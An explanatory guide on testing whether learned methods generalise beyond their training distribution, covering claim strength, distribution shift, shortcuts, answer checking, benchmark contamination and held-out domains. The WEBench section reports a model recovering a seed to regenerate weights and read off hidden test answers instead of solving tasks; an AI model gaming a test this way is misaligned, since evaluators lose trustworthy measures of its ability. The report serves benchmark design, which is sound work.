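# How to test whether a learned method works beyond its training distribution, up to arbitrary inputs

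## What it means for a learned method to generalise

A learned system generalises when it gives correct answers on inputs that were not used in its training. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs match a collection of examples. A developer can't read the weights to check the rule, as a programmer can with a hand-written addition routine, and a system that matches every example may still fail on an input nobody tried. Developers therefore test on new inputs, usually of the same kind as the training examples, and a good score shows that the system works on inputs of that kind. It doesn't show that the system also works on longer inputs, on scans from another hospital, or on any input a user might enter. The evidence needed to show that depends on what the developer claims.

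The *method* is the system under test together with everything it may use, which could be its weights alone or also written reasoning or the ability to run code. The training inputs were drawn from the *training distribution*, $P$, a probability distribution that determines which inputs can occur and how often. The *target domain*, $\mathcal{X}$, is the full set of inputs on which someone claims the method works. A *loss* $\ell(f(x),y)$ is a number that measures how bad the method's output $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. For a task with exact answers, the natural loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average of this loss over a stated distribution is the *failure rate*, the probability of a wrong answer on an input from that distribution.

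A network might be trained to add whole numbers using pairs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $10^{15}-1$, so that neither number has more than 15 digits. The target domain might be all pairs of numbers of up to 20 digits or, more ambitiously, all pairs of whole numbers. Nine-tenths of the numbers below $10^{15}$ have exactly 15 digits, and the chance of drawing two numbers of five digits or fewer is one in $10^{20}$. So although 2 + 2 lies within the training range, in practice it will never appear in the training set or in a random test set drawn the same way. If the developer instead picked each number's length at random and then its digits, the training distribution would be different but would cover the same pairs.

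### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim worth making is the *in-distribution claim* that the average loss on new samples from the training distribution is at most a small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Most learning theory concerns this quantity, partly because testers can measure it. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) notes that, for a fixed model, the average over $n$ samples typically lies within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the true value. But rare failures barely change an average. Suppose the adding network loses a carry whenever the carry has to pass through eight or more columns in a row. This happens in about three of every hundred million random pairs of 15-digit numbers, so the network would most likely get a perfect score on a test of a million random pairs.

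A *named-shift claim* has the same form with another distribution $Q$ in place of $P$, for instance uniformly random pairs of 20-digit numbers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad Q\neq P$$

Success on a new test distribution is evidence about that distribution only. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that the Neural GPU, a network from 2015, worked on random binary arithmetic problems 100 times as long as its training examples, but that later diagnostics found failures on long carries and symmetric inputs. Both findings can be true of the same architecture because long random numbers rarely contain long carries.

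A *family claim* covers every distribution in a stated set $\mathcal{E}$. These distributions are often called environments, and they may correspond to different hospitals, years, user groups or prompt templates. The symbol sup (supremum) denotes the worst case over $\mathcal{E}$.

$$\sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) defines the "out-of-distribution" loss that a learner should minimise as this worst case. For the adder, the family might hold one distribution for each length from 1 to 20 digits. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a family that is too large includes environments with arbitrary labels, so no method can succeed. But a narrower family may miss the shift that matters in use. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu,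 Liu and colleagues, 2024) also calls for assumptions about both the type and the degree of shift.

The *arbitrary-input claim* drops averages over inputs altogether. Writing $y(x)$ for the right answer to $x$:

$$\sup_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \ell(f(x),y(x))=0,\qquad\text{that is, for all } x\in\mathcal{X},\ f(x)\text{ is right}$$

György and colleagues call the pursuit of this goal exact learning, a term they take from Dana Angluin's 1988 work, and observe that it is the same as doing well under the worst possible distribution of inputs. This is because the average error over any distribution cannot exceed the error on the worst input, and a distribution that puts all its weight on that input has an average error equal to it. The arbitrary-input claim is therefore a family claim in which the family includes every distribution over the target domain, with the right answers held fixed.

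The four claims differ in where the words "for all" stand. The in-distribution and named-shift claims contain only an average. In the family claim "for all" ranges over distributions, with an average still inside each one, and rare failures survive there. Among random pairs of 20-digit numbers, fewer than one in $10^{19}$ has a carry that starts in the units column and runs the full width. A network that gets every such sum wrong therefore satisfies the family claim for all 20 lengths with room to spare, while a single one of those sums refutes the arbitrary-input claim. (The ranking by strength also assumes that the family contains $P$ and $Q$. Low error on 20-digit numbers alone implies nothing about 15-digit ones.)

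*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) holds that a model that learned addition on 16-digit numbers should be right at a million digits, and that 95% accuracy on an exact task does not count as having basically learned it. This standard is plainly correct for testing a claim that a method works on arbitrary inputs. It is too strict for judging whether a method is useful, since one that is right 95% of the time can still help where something else checks its answers.

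There are $10^{30}$ ordered pairs of whole numbers below $10^{15}$ and $10^{40}$ pairs below $10^{20}$, so the training range holds one in ten billion of the pairs in the larger domain. Testing every pair in the training range would take about thirty trillion years at a billion sums a second, and even a perfect score would leave the rest of the larger domain untested. If the target domain is all whole numbers, the tested share is zero. Most people would still bet that a network that gets $10^{30}$ sums right has learned something about addition, and they may be right, but counting the tested pairs doesn't support that bet.

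### Three ways a distribution can shift

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ factors in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and the standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the relation of input to label, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and then tested on cartoons. It also describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or physical activity, but would have been of little use on real patients.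 When a device fails in this way, nothing in it is broken, and Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the US regulator's categories for reporting malfunctions do not accommodate such failures well.

Under *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common in winter while its symptoms stay the same. Under *concept shift*, the relation between input and label changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so the same picture of a glass has different correct labels in different places.

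Papers use the term "semantic shift" differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a change in the relation between input and label, and includes the case where a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown a fox. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses it for a change in a nuisance mechanism while the underlying task stays the same, so it is safer to ask which factor changed than to rely on the name.

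For addition, the input determines the correct answer as long as the plus sign keeps its meaning, so concept shift cannot occur, and going from 15 to 20 digits is a covariate shift. For other tasks, unrestricted concept shift would make any broad claim about generalisation hopeless. In the textbook's example, the pictures stay the same but everything labelled "cat" is now labelled "dog". Training data collected earlier would be the same with or without this change, so no learner could have prepared for it.

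### Why data alone cannot settle the matter

The difficulty remains even when the correct answer is specified for every input. A rule that keeps only the last 15 digits of each number and adds the results agrees with addition on all $10^{30}$ pairs in the training range, but is wrong on every pair outside it. No test inside the training range, however large, can distinguish this rule from real addition. The rule is also plausible, since a machine that stores only the last 15 digits of each number would follow it.

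*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states the point generally. If a function maps $n$ possible inputs to $k$ possible outputs, and we observe the right output at $m$ of the inputs, then exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations. At any unobserved input, each of the $k$ outputs is the value of $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions. So if all functions were equally likely beforehand, all $k$ outputs remain equally likely at every unobserved input.

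Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, $f_1(x)=x$, fits these points, and so does $f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, because the added product is 0 at all three. The two functions differ elsewhere: at 0, $f_1$ gives 0 and $f_2$ gives 9. One may object that $f_1$ belongs to a small class of simple functions, the 361 straight lines, while $f_2$ needs a cubic. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that $f_2$ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, the cubics that share its two leading terms. That class looks contrived to a human reader, but the three data points give no reason to reject it. They trace the problem to David Hume, who asked what justifies inferring the future from the past, and to Nelson Goodman's later version of it.

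The same argument works for distributions. Let $A$ be a set of inputs that never occur in training but do occur in use, such as pairs with a 16-digit number. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes two tasks that have the same right answers outside $A$ and opposite ones on $A$. Both tasks produce identical training data, so a learner given only that data returns the same predictor for both, and that predictor must fail on $A$ for one of them.

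Every inference beyond the data rests on an assumption about the task or the learner. Assumptions built into the learner, such as those that come with its architecture, are usually called its *inductive bias*. Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) accept that every procedure working from data alone must have such a bias, but they resist the sceptical conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified. They point out that many algorithms take a model as input as well as data, which makes the bias explicit. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) object to weighting all functions equally. They argue that real problems mostly have short descriptions and that neural networks are biased towards functions that do too. They found that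 networks designed for images could compress datasets from seemingly unrelated fields.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a bias's success on past problems does not justify trusting it on the next one, because that success is just one more set of observations and the same counting argument applies. This seems logically right, but it shows only that when networks succeed outside their training range, the learner or the task supplied something the data did not, not that networks fail there. Finite data can even be enough to determine the rule, under explicit assumptions about the class of possible rules.

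An experiment by Papazov and colleagues shows that training can favour rules that generalise even when the training data do not exclude rules that fail. They trained small networks that read and write symbols on an unbounded grid, using step-by-step traces of schoolbook arithmetic. For addition, the traces covered numbers of at most three digits. They also built by hand a controller for binary addition that reproduces every correct trace up to the training length but stops too early on longer numbers. Even a training set with every pair of numbers of up to three digits could not have excluded this controller. It needs only 14 internal states, against 11 for the correct one, and the larger networks in one sweep had ample room for it. Yet five of the six configurations in that sweep reached the test limit of 5,000 digits. Papazov and colleagues leave open what in the training procedure causes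 this bias and how reliable it is.

Designers can also build the bias in by hand. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained a sorting network on sequences of length 16 and got perfect results at lengths 64 and 128. Their design closely follows the steps of one known sorting algorithm. When they removed part of the extra supervision about the algorithm's position in its inner loop, the network failed even at length 16.

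### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution but not across the target domain. The term in this sense comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which sorts decision rules into nested sets. Of all possible rules, some fit the training examples, and some of those also pass a test on fresh examples from the same distribution. The rules that pass include the intended solution, which keeps working when the distribution changes, and shortcuts, which fail. An ordinary test therefore catches overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but fails on fresh ones from the same distribution, but it doesn't catch shortcuts.

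In their image example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network did well on new pictures with the same placement, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes were in other places, so it had been using position. A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because it applies the same filters all over the picture. The architecture therefore affects which of the rules that fit the data a network learns.

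*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) trained very small language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Because both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer always equals the carry from the tens column, which is 0 or 1. The rule "write 1 if there is a carry, otherwise 0" therefore gives the correct hundreds digit for every training example, but for 241 + 320 it gives 0 instead of 5.

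Shintani first had to address a more basic failure to handle a change in format. A model that scored 92.0% on the training format scored 0.08% on the same sums when each number had an extra leading zero. Models that had also trained on the padded format still got less than 1% of genuine three-digit sums right, and at the hundreds place they gave the carry digit a much higher score than the correct digit. Training on examples aimed at this confusion reversed the preference, while the same amount of extra training on repeated familiar sums did not. Even then, accuracy on three-digit sums rose only to between 2.5% and 4.5%, because errors in the lower digits remained. Missing facts cannot explain these failures, since all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry had appeared in training.

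## Stating the claim and deciding what counts as a right answer

In Shintani's sums, the model was wrong on almost all inputs with an extra leading zero, as in 057. These failures count against the developer's claim if it covers numbers written that way, but not if it covers only ordinary notation. The claim has to be in writing before anyone runs a test, because a developer who decides its scope after seeing the scores can always limit it to the inputs that passed.

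Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes describing every test, and every intended use, by five fields: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The population should be a rule that generates or admits cases, because a label such as "legal tasks" doesn't tell a tester which inputs belong. A statement for the adding network might look like this:

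| Field | Entry for the adding network |
|---|---|
| Object | One saved set of weights, with no access to code |
| Population | All ordered pairs of whole numbers of up to 20 digits, in ordinary notation without leading zeros |
| Conditions | One attempt per sum, with no randomness in the output |
| Outcome | The output consists of exactly the digits of the sum |
| Period | These weights only; a retrained network needs a new test |

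### Fixing the method

Two systems with the same weights can be different methods. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 1,000 pairs of school arithmetic problems, each a published problem and a version with new names and numbers. The model tried every problem in three ways. It got 97.9% of the published problems and 96.6% of the altered ones right by reasoning in words, 97.2% and 95.5% by writing a single Python program, and 96.4% and 95.0% by writing and running code step by step.

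The three methods did not differ significantly in how many problems changed from right to wrong or back, but they failed on different problems. In one problem, the task is to find how many hours a man spends writing letters each week, and the answer is 3. The other two methods were right every time, but the step-by-step method gave 6 on all eight copies of the published version, apparently because it counted the letters he received as well as those he sent.

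For addition, access to code matters much more. Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly, so a model allowed to run code only has to copy two numbers into a program and copy the result out. A tester should therefore look for copying errors when the model can run code, and for lost carries when testing the weights alone. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) studied eight small open-weight models on school problems. Accuracy was lower with larger numbers in four to six of the models, depending on how the prompt was worded, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the models wrote Python functions instead.

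The method also includes the prompt, the number of attempts, any limit on time or length, and the version of every tool. If the developer changes one of these after the test, the old score is only indirect evidence about the new method.

### The domain and the pass rule

Users will type things like "12 + + 7" or leave out a number. The developer can exclude such inputs from the domain, or include them and specify the right response, such as an error message. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) takes the second approach for school problems. Its prompts tell the model not to invent an answer when a question has a false premise or lacks necessary information, and to explain briefly why it can't be answered. Without such a rule, a tester can't say whether a confident answer to an unanswerable question is a failure.

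The statement must also specify how to count "I don't know". If refusals are neither right nor wrong, a network that correctly adds numbers of up to 15 digits and refuses all longer ones never fails, even though it does nothing outside its training range. Refusing a valid input must therefore count as a failure under the arbitrary-input claim. A developer who wants to allow refusals can make the weaker claim that the method is right whenever it answers, and should then report how often it answers in each part of the domain.

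The *pass rule* turns an output into a pass or a fail. Language models give their answers in sentences, so graders of arithmetic problems often take the last number in the response. Such a grader would extract 2 from "The sum is 12, which I checked in 2 ways". Formatting can also lower a score even when the arithmetic is no harder. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt, one model, Meta-Llama-3-8B, often returned no answer.

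### Checking answers far from the training data

The correctness check has to work on the inputs where the method might fail, and checks can have a limited range too. For addition, the obvious check is a *reference program* that computes the sum by a known procedure. But many programs store numbers in double-precision floating point, which represents every whole number exactly only up to $2^{53}$, about $9\times10^{15}$. Sums of two numbers below $10^{15}$ stay under this limit, so the check is right on every possible training input. At 20 digits, the format rounds neighbouring whole numbers to the same value, and the check would mark most correct answers wrong. Exact integer arithmetic avoids the problem, and comparing two independently written programs on long inputs can catch other bugs.

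Many tasks have no reference program, or only one that is too slow. For these, a tester can start from a known answer and build the instance from it. For example, multiplying two large primes produces a factoring problem whose solution the tester already has, even if no computer could factor the product in a reasonable time. This works at any size, but it covers only the instances that the construction can produce, and products of two large primes are a small and special part of the whole numbers. In other tasks, the instance may also have a right answer that the tester did not plant. The construction can also leave traces that let a method find the answer without solving the problem.

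Without any known answer, a tester can still check whether several outputs fit together. Addition gives the same result in either order:

$$f(a,b)=f(b,a)$$

A network that breaks this equation is wrong on at least one of the two inputs, whatever the sum is. Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, and its main economic advantage is that one relation can check any number of automatically generated tests. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines a relation as a set $R\subset X^n\times Y^n$ of permitted combinations of $n$ inputs and their $n$ outputs. In its language example, replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change whether a model labels a sentence as positive or negative. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large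 Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 tests on three language models using 36 relations.

A network can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. One that always outputs 0 satisfies $f(a,b)=f(b,a)$ everywhere, and so does a rule that drops all but the last 15 digits of each number before adding. That rule breaks $f(a,b+1)=f(a,b)+1$ only when $b$ ends in fifteen nines, which a random test will practically never hit, but it breaks $f(a,0)=a$ for every $a$ with more than 15 digits. The choice of relation can therefore matter more than the number of tests. If these last two relations hold for all whole numbers, $f$ must be addition, because one can start from $f(a,0)=a$ and count up to any $b$, but a finite sample of tests can't establish that they do. In language, the relation itself may be false. Few synonyms are exact, so if replacing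 a word with a synonym changes the model's label, the fault may lie in the substitution rather than the model.

People can label the answers to tasks that no program can grade, but they make mistakes. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned new school arithmetic problems and had a second group of annotators solve each one without seeing the intended answer. They discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419 of the 2,108 drafts at this stage. Agreement is likely to be lower on the harder and more unusual inputs that matter most for generalisation.

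A question may also have two readings. In one of Kutakh's problems, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli, and 40 fewer corn than "the number of cannolis". He ends up with 200 items if that means the 60 he bought, and 240 if it means the 100 he now has. On altered versions of this problem, the code-based methods failed on 9 of 11 copies and written reasoning failed on 2. Kutakh concludes that code-based methods are more likely to set a problem up wrongly when its surface changes. That may be right, but an answer key that accepts only one reading could have produced the same gap.

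### What training covered

The developer of the adding network can list its training pairs, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory can list the training data of a large language model. Such a model learns from a large part of the public web, sometimes including the tests used to evaluate it. This overlap is called *contamination*, and it means the test measures recall as well as ability. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model whose training data included three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same base model after training on a similar amount of clean data.

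*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of contamination in base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Given a few solved examples and one test question, some models answered the question and then wrote out other test questions word for word, with their answers, although none of these were in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, reproduced 80.1% of the test items in GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, and 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, in one case with a spelling mistake from the original. Counting every reproduced item as wrong cut its GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. Across 20 benchmarks, the same adjustment moved the model from first to last of the four tested.

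The corrected score probably understates the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway. But a model that reproduces none of the items may still have trained on them, because the method counts only exact matches. The search also cannot detect what *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls benchmaxxing, where a developer trains on large amounts of similar material without using the test items. This matters as much as leakage for a test of generalisation, because the training distribution then covers the kind of input that was supposed to be new.

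One remedy is to write new problems. Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that resembles GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the strongest models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

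*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that such a gap could equally come from imperfect matching, if the new problems were harder in some way nobody measured. Two of the original findings make this less likely. People solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps. But the correlation was only moderate, so memorisation probably explains only part of the gap.

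The other remedy is to regenerate items from templates. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could change, and drew 50 versions of each. Conditions on the variables kept the problems sensible, for example by ensuring that a total divided into whole numbers. All 25 models did worse on the new versions, although for some, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

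Later work has weakened that conclusion. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for the similarity between versions of the same template, and found a significant change in only 8. They also found that the regenerated problems contained larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, 4 of the 8 changes were no longer significant. The regenerated problems were both less familiar and harder arithmetically, so either difference could have lowered the scores.

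*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the irrelevant-clause test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using newly generated clauses because the original ones were never released. Across all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the 2024 test. But many of the clauses could reasonably affect the answer, such as one stating that a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers. A second language model classified the clause as irrelevant in 117 questions, and on those accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. This filter removed seven in eight questions and may have removed fair but difficult ones. However, a more lenient filter kept 36% of the questions, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

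Strong models now lose very little on regenerated school problems, as the 1.3-point drop for written reasoning in Kutakh's experiment also shows. Some smaller models still lose more. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the open SDAR-Chat models scored 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. More drastic changes cause larger drops. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the presentation of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, and accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the open-weight model Qwen3 fell to zero on some alterations. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks lowered the score of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0% and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of this may again come from harder tasks rather than lost familiarity.

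### Ruling out guesses, leaks and easy baselines

A new test item can still be too easy to pass. Suppose a tester asks a network to add a random 20-digit number and a random 5-digit number, and scores it by the share of digits it gets right. A program that copies the longer number would get about three-quarters of the digits right.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, designed a benchmark called WEBench to exclude such explanations. It tests whether a language model can build, modify and analyse small neural networks by working directly on their weights, without training them. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, the main model in the study, received a task statement and usually some weight files. It could write its own analysis programs but could run a network at most 50 times, and it had one attempt per instance. A valid instance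 had to meet four conditions:

- **Reference:** a stored answer passes the grader, which shows that a passing answer exists.
- **No bypass:** neither the stored answer nor the hidden test material leaks, and an uninformed guess passes less than 1% of the time.
- **Baseline survival:** a set of simple procedures, fixed in advance, fails on the instance.
- **Feasibility:** a written argument explains how permitted steps could lead from the supplied information to a passing answer.

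Early versions of the tasks still had leaks. In five groups of tasks, the networks' initial weights came from a random-number generator with a short starting value, and training left some of those weights unchanged. Astra tried to recover the starting value on 25 instances and succeeded on 15. In one case it reconstructed the generator's entire internal state, regenerated the initial weights and read off the hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these instances and rebuilt the tasks. On one rebuilt task, which asks for the names of a classifier's shuffled outputs, Astra's passes fell from four in five to none.

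On the final benchmark, Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 scored instances, or 83%. A miss counted only if someone had demonstrated a permitted solution to that instance. This rule excluded 149 misses, and counting them as failures would lower the pass rate to 76%. The 83% figure is appropriate for measuring success on problems known to be solvable, while 76% is appropriate for measuring success across all the benchmark's instances.

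Astra passed all 448 instances in which the supplied weights and the specification determine the right answer. In one such task, a network contains several counters, and Astra had to find how many steps pass before each output repeats. The number can exceed $10^{13}$, but one permitted run shows only 1,024 steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods using the Chinese remainder theorem. It was right on all 20 instances without running the network.

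Astra passed only 514 of the 742 instances (69%) where the right answer depends on real data it didn't receive, such as photographs. It passed 256 of the other 271, which came with a stated statistical model. In one task that depends on photographs, it had to make a classifier of 20 dog and cat breeds predict ten new classes, each combining two similar breeds. Astra averaged the two breeds' weights, or nearly so, and failed on all ten networks. Each photograph shows only one of the two breeds, so averaging lowers the right class's score. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position works on eight of the ten networks.

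The comparison doesn't establish that missing data caused the failures, because it doesn't separate the effect of missing data from that of trained weights. Every task that supplied weights and depended on unseen data also used weights learned by training, while many of the 448 instances used weights written by a program. The 448 passes out of 448 also don't establish that Astra works on arbitrary inputs, because they cover only the instances that the generators of 26 task families produced.

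WEBench handles the problem of several things changing at once better than GSM-Symbolic does. Most of its task families form a *ladder*, a sequence of tasks that differ in one stated factor, such as a size limit or how badly a network is damaged, with matched instances at each level. The pass rate on program-written weights was 100% at every level, but where the answer depended on unseen data, it fell from 78% on the easiest level to 55% on the hardest.

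The main limitation is that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani chose the levels and added families while watching where Astra failed, so the 83% describes this collection of tasks, not work on network weights in general. Selection also affects comparisons between models. On 30 instances from tasks where Astra had done worst, Astra had passed 43% and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 97%. Some of Astra's failures on those instances were presumably bad luck, so Astra would probably have scored above 43% on a second attempt, and part of the apparent progress comes from the choice of instances.

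### Keeping test sets in reserve

Developers also adapt their methods to the tests. Suppose 20 versions of a network are each right on 90% of inputs, with independent errors, and the developer scores them all on 100 test cases. The highest-scoring version will typically get about 95%, although it is no more accurate than the rest. Once a developer has used a test set to choose between versions or decide what to fix, the set has become *validation data* (data used to tune a method), and a score on it is no longer a fair estimate of accuracy on new inputs.

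A test set for the final claim should therefore be used only once, or very few times. A developer who expects to revise the method needs several, and should open each only when a version is ready to be judged. For addition, a new random set is easy to generate, but new numbers from the same generator don't always test performance beyond the training distribution. If the developer saw failures on long carries and added long carries to the training data, new sums with long carries are no longer outside that distribution. The next set has to contain a different kind of problem, perhaps adding a very long number to a very short one.

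Test questions are harder to keep secret with commercial models, because the tester has to send them to the company that runs the model. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and held back extra problems in case the rest leaked this way. They promised to publish the set by June 2025, or earlier if open models reached 95%.

### When sound results do not join up

A test result often serves as one step towards a wider claim, and each step may have good evidence while the wider claim has none. Reynolds calls this a non-composition principle. Writing $C_1$ and $C_2$ for two inferences and $C_2\circ C_1$ for the inference that runs the first and then the second,

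$$\text{Warr}(C_1)\wedge\text{Warr}(C_2)\not\Rightarrow\text{Warr}(C_2\circ C_1)$$

where Warr means that the evidence is good enough for the intended use.

Suppose a language model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in memos from a product that searches a legal database. Even if both results are correct, the reviewed memos may be unreliable, because the product could overlook a controlling case in 20% of its searches and leave a fifth of the memos defective. Neither study would detect this, since the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers weren't checking for missing cases. You can see the gap by comparing the five fields of the two studies, because the object, the population and the outcome all differ.

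The inference can fail even when every field matches. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ whether its draft has a defect, and $Z$ whether a defect remains after review. Then

$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_d P(Z\mid D=d,B)\,P(D=d\mid B)$$

A study of review that pools all systems estimates $P(Z\mid D)$, which can be used in place of $P(Z\mid D,B)$ if review works equally well on every system's defects. For example, a high-scoring system might produce 100 defective drafts in 1,000 and a low-scoring one 300. If reviewers catch all 300 from the low-scoring system, because the defects are obvious, but only 60 of the 100 from the high-scoring one, their overall catch rate is 90%. That rate predicts that 10 of the high-scoring system's 1,000 drafts will still be defective after review, but the actual number is 40.

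Reynolds also works through what a law firm could do instead, using made-up results. The firm wants to use the product for two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how long reasonable notice should be. It freezes the whole configuration, including the database index and the review instructions, and sets aside 200 later requests of each kind that were not used in development. Before the product writes any memos, two lawyers list the controlling authorities for each request and flag disputed cases. The firm also decides in advance that the product passes only if the evidence shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a substantive defect, and if no reviewed memo contains a citation that cannot be traced to a source.

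In the example, 1 of the 200 termination-clause memos is defective after review. The upper confidence limit is 2.35%, so the claim passes. When the firm plants irrelevant cases near the top of the search results, 2 memos are defective and the limit rises to 3.11%, which leaves that claim unresolved. For reasonable notice, 18 memos are defective and the claim fails. The firm can now use the product for termination clauses, with review, until it changes the model or the database. This conclusion doesn't depend on the product's benchmark score, and it doesn't show whether a higher score goes with fewer defects. To learn that, the firm would need to test several products with different scores, and it tested only one.

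## Holding out whole sources, domains and datasets

Even when every item in a test set is new, the items may come from the same sources as the training data. Suppose a developer collects chest scans from five hospitals, mixes them and sets aside a tenth at random. Each hospital then contributes to both parts. If one hospital treats mostly severe cases, a network can score well by recognising that hospital's scanner, and this shortcut works on the random test set as well as in training. The developer can instead train on four hospitals and test on the fifth, where recognising a familiar scanner no longer helps. Repeating this so that each hospital is left out once is called *leave-one-domain-out testing*.

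In this literature, a *domain* is a group of inputs with a common origin, such as a hospital, camera, author, year or dataset. "Unit" is a safer word, because the target domain is something else. If there are $k$ units and $f_{-e}$ is the network trained on all of them except unit $e$, the usual summary is the average accuracy on the unit left out:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{k}\text{acc}(f_{-e},\,e)$$

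This average describes $k$ different networks. The developer normally releases another network, trained on all the data, so the average is evidence about the training procedure. A claim about one saved set of weights has to be tested on units that were not used at any point in its training.

### Choosing the unit

The held-out unit should be something that could carry a shortcut and that will be new when people use the method. A developer who wants to sell to new hospitals should hold out whole hospitals, because patients at the same hospital share its scanners and staff. Holding out patients is enough if the system will stay in the five original hospitals. To test for change over time, the developer should hold out the latest year and not rotate the held-out year, since training on 2026 to predict 2024 uses information that nobody would have had in 2024.

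Units can also overlap in ways their labels don't show. In Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each unit is rotated by a different angle. The usual version uses the same 1,000 digit images in every unit, so a network tested on a new angle has already seen the same handwriting at other angles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treated this as leaked test data and gave each angle its own digits.

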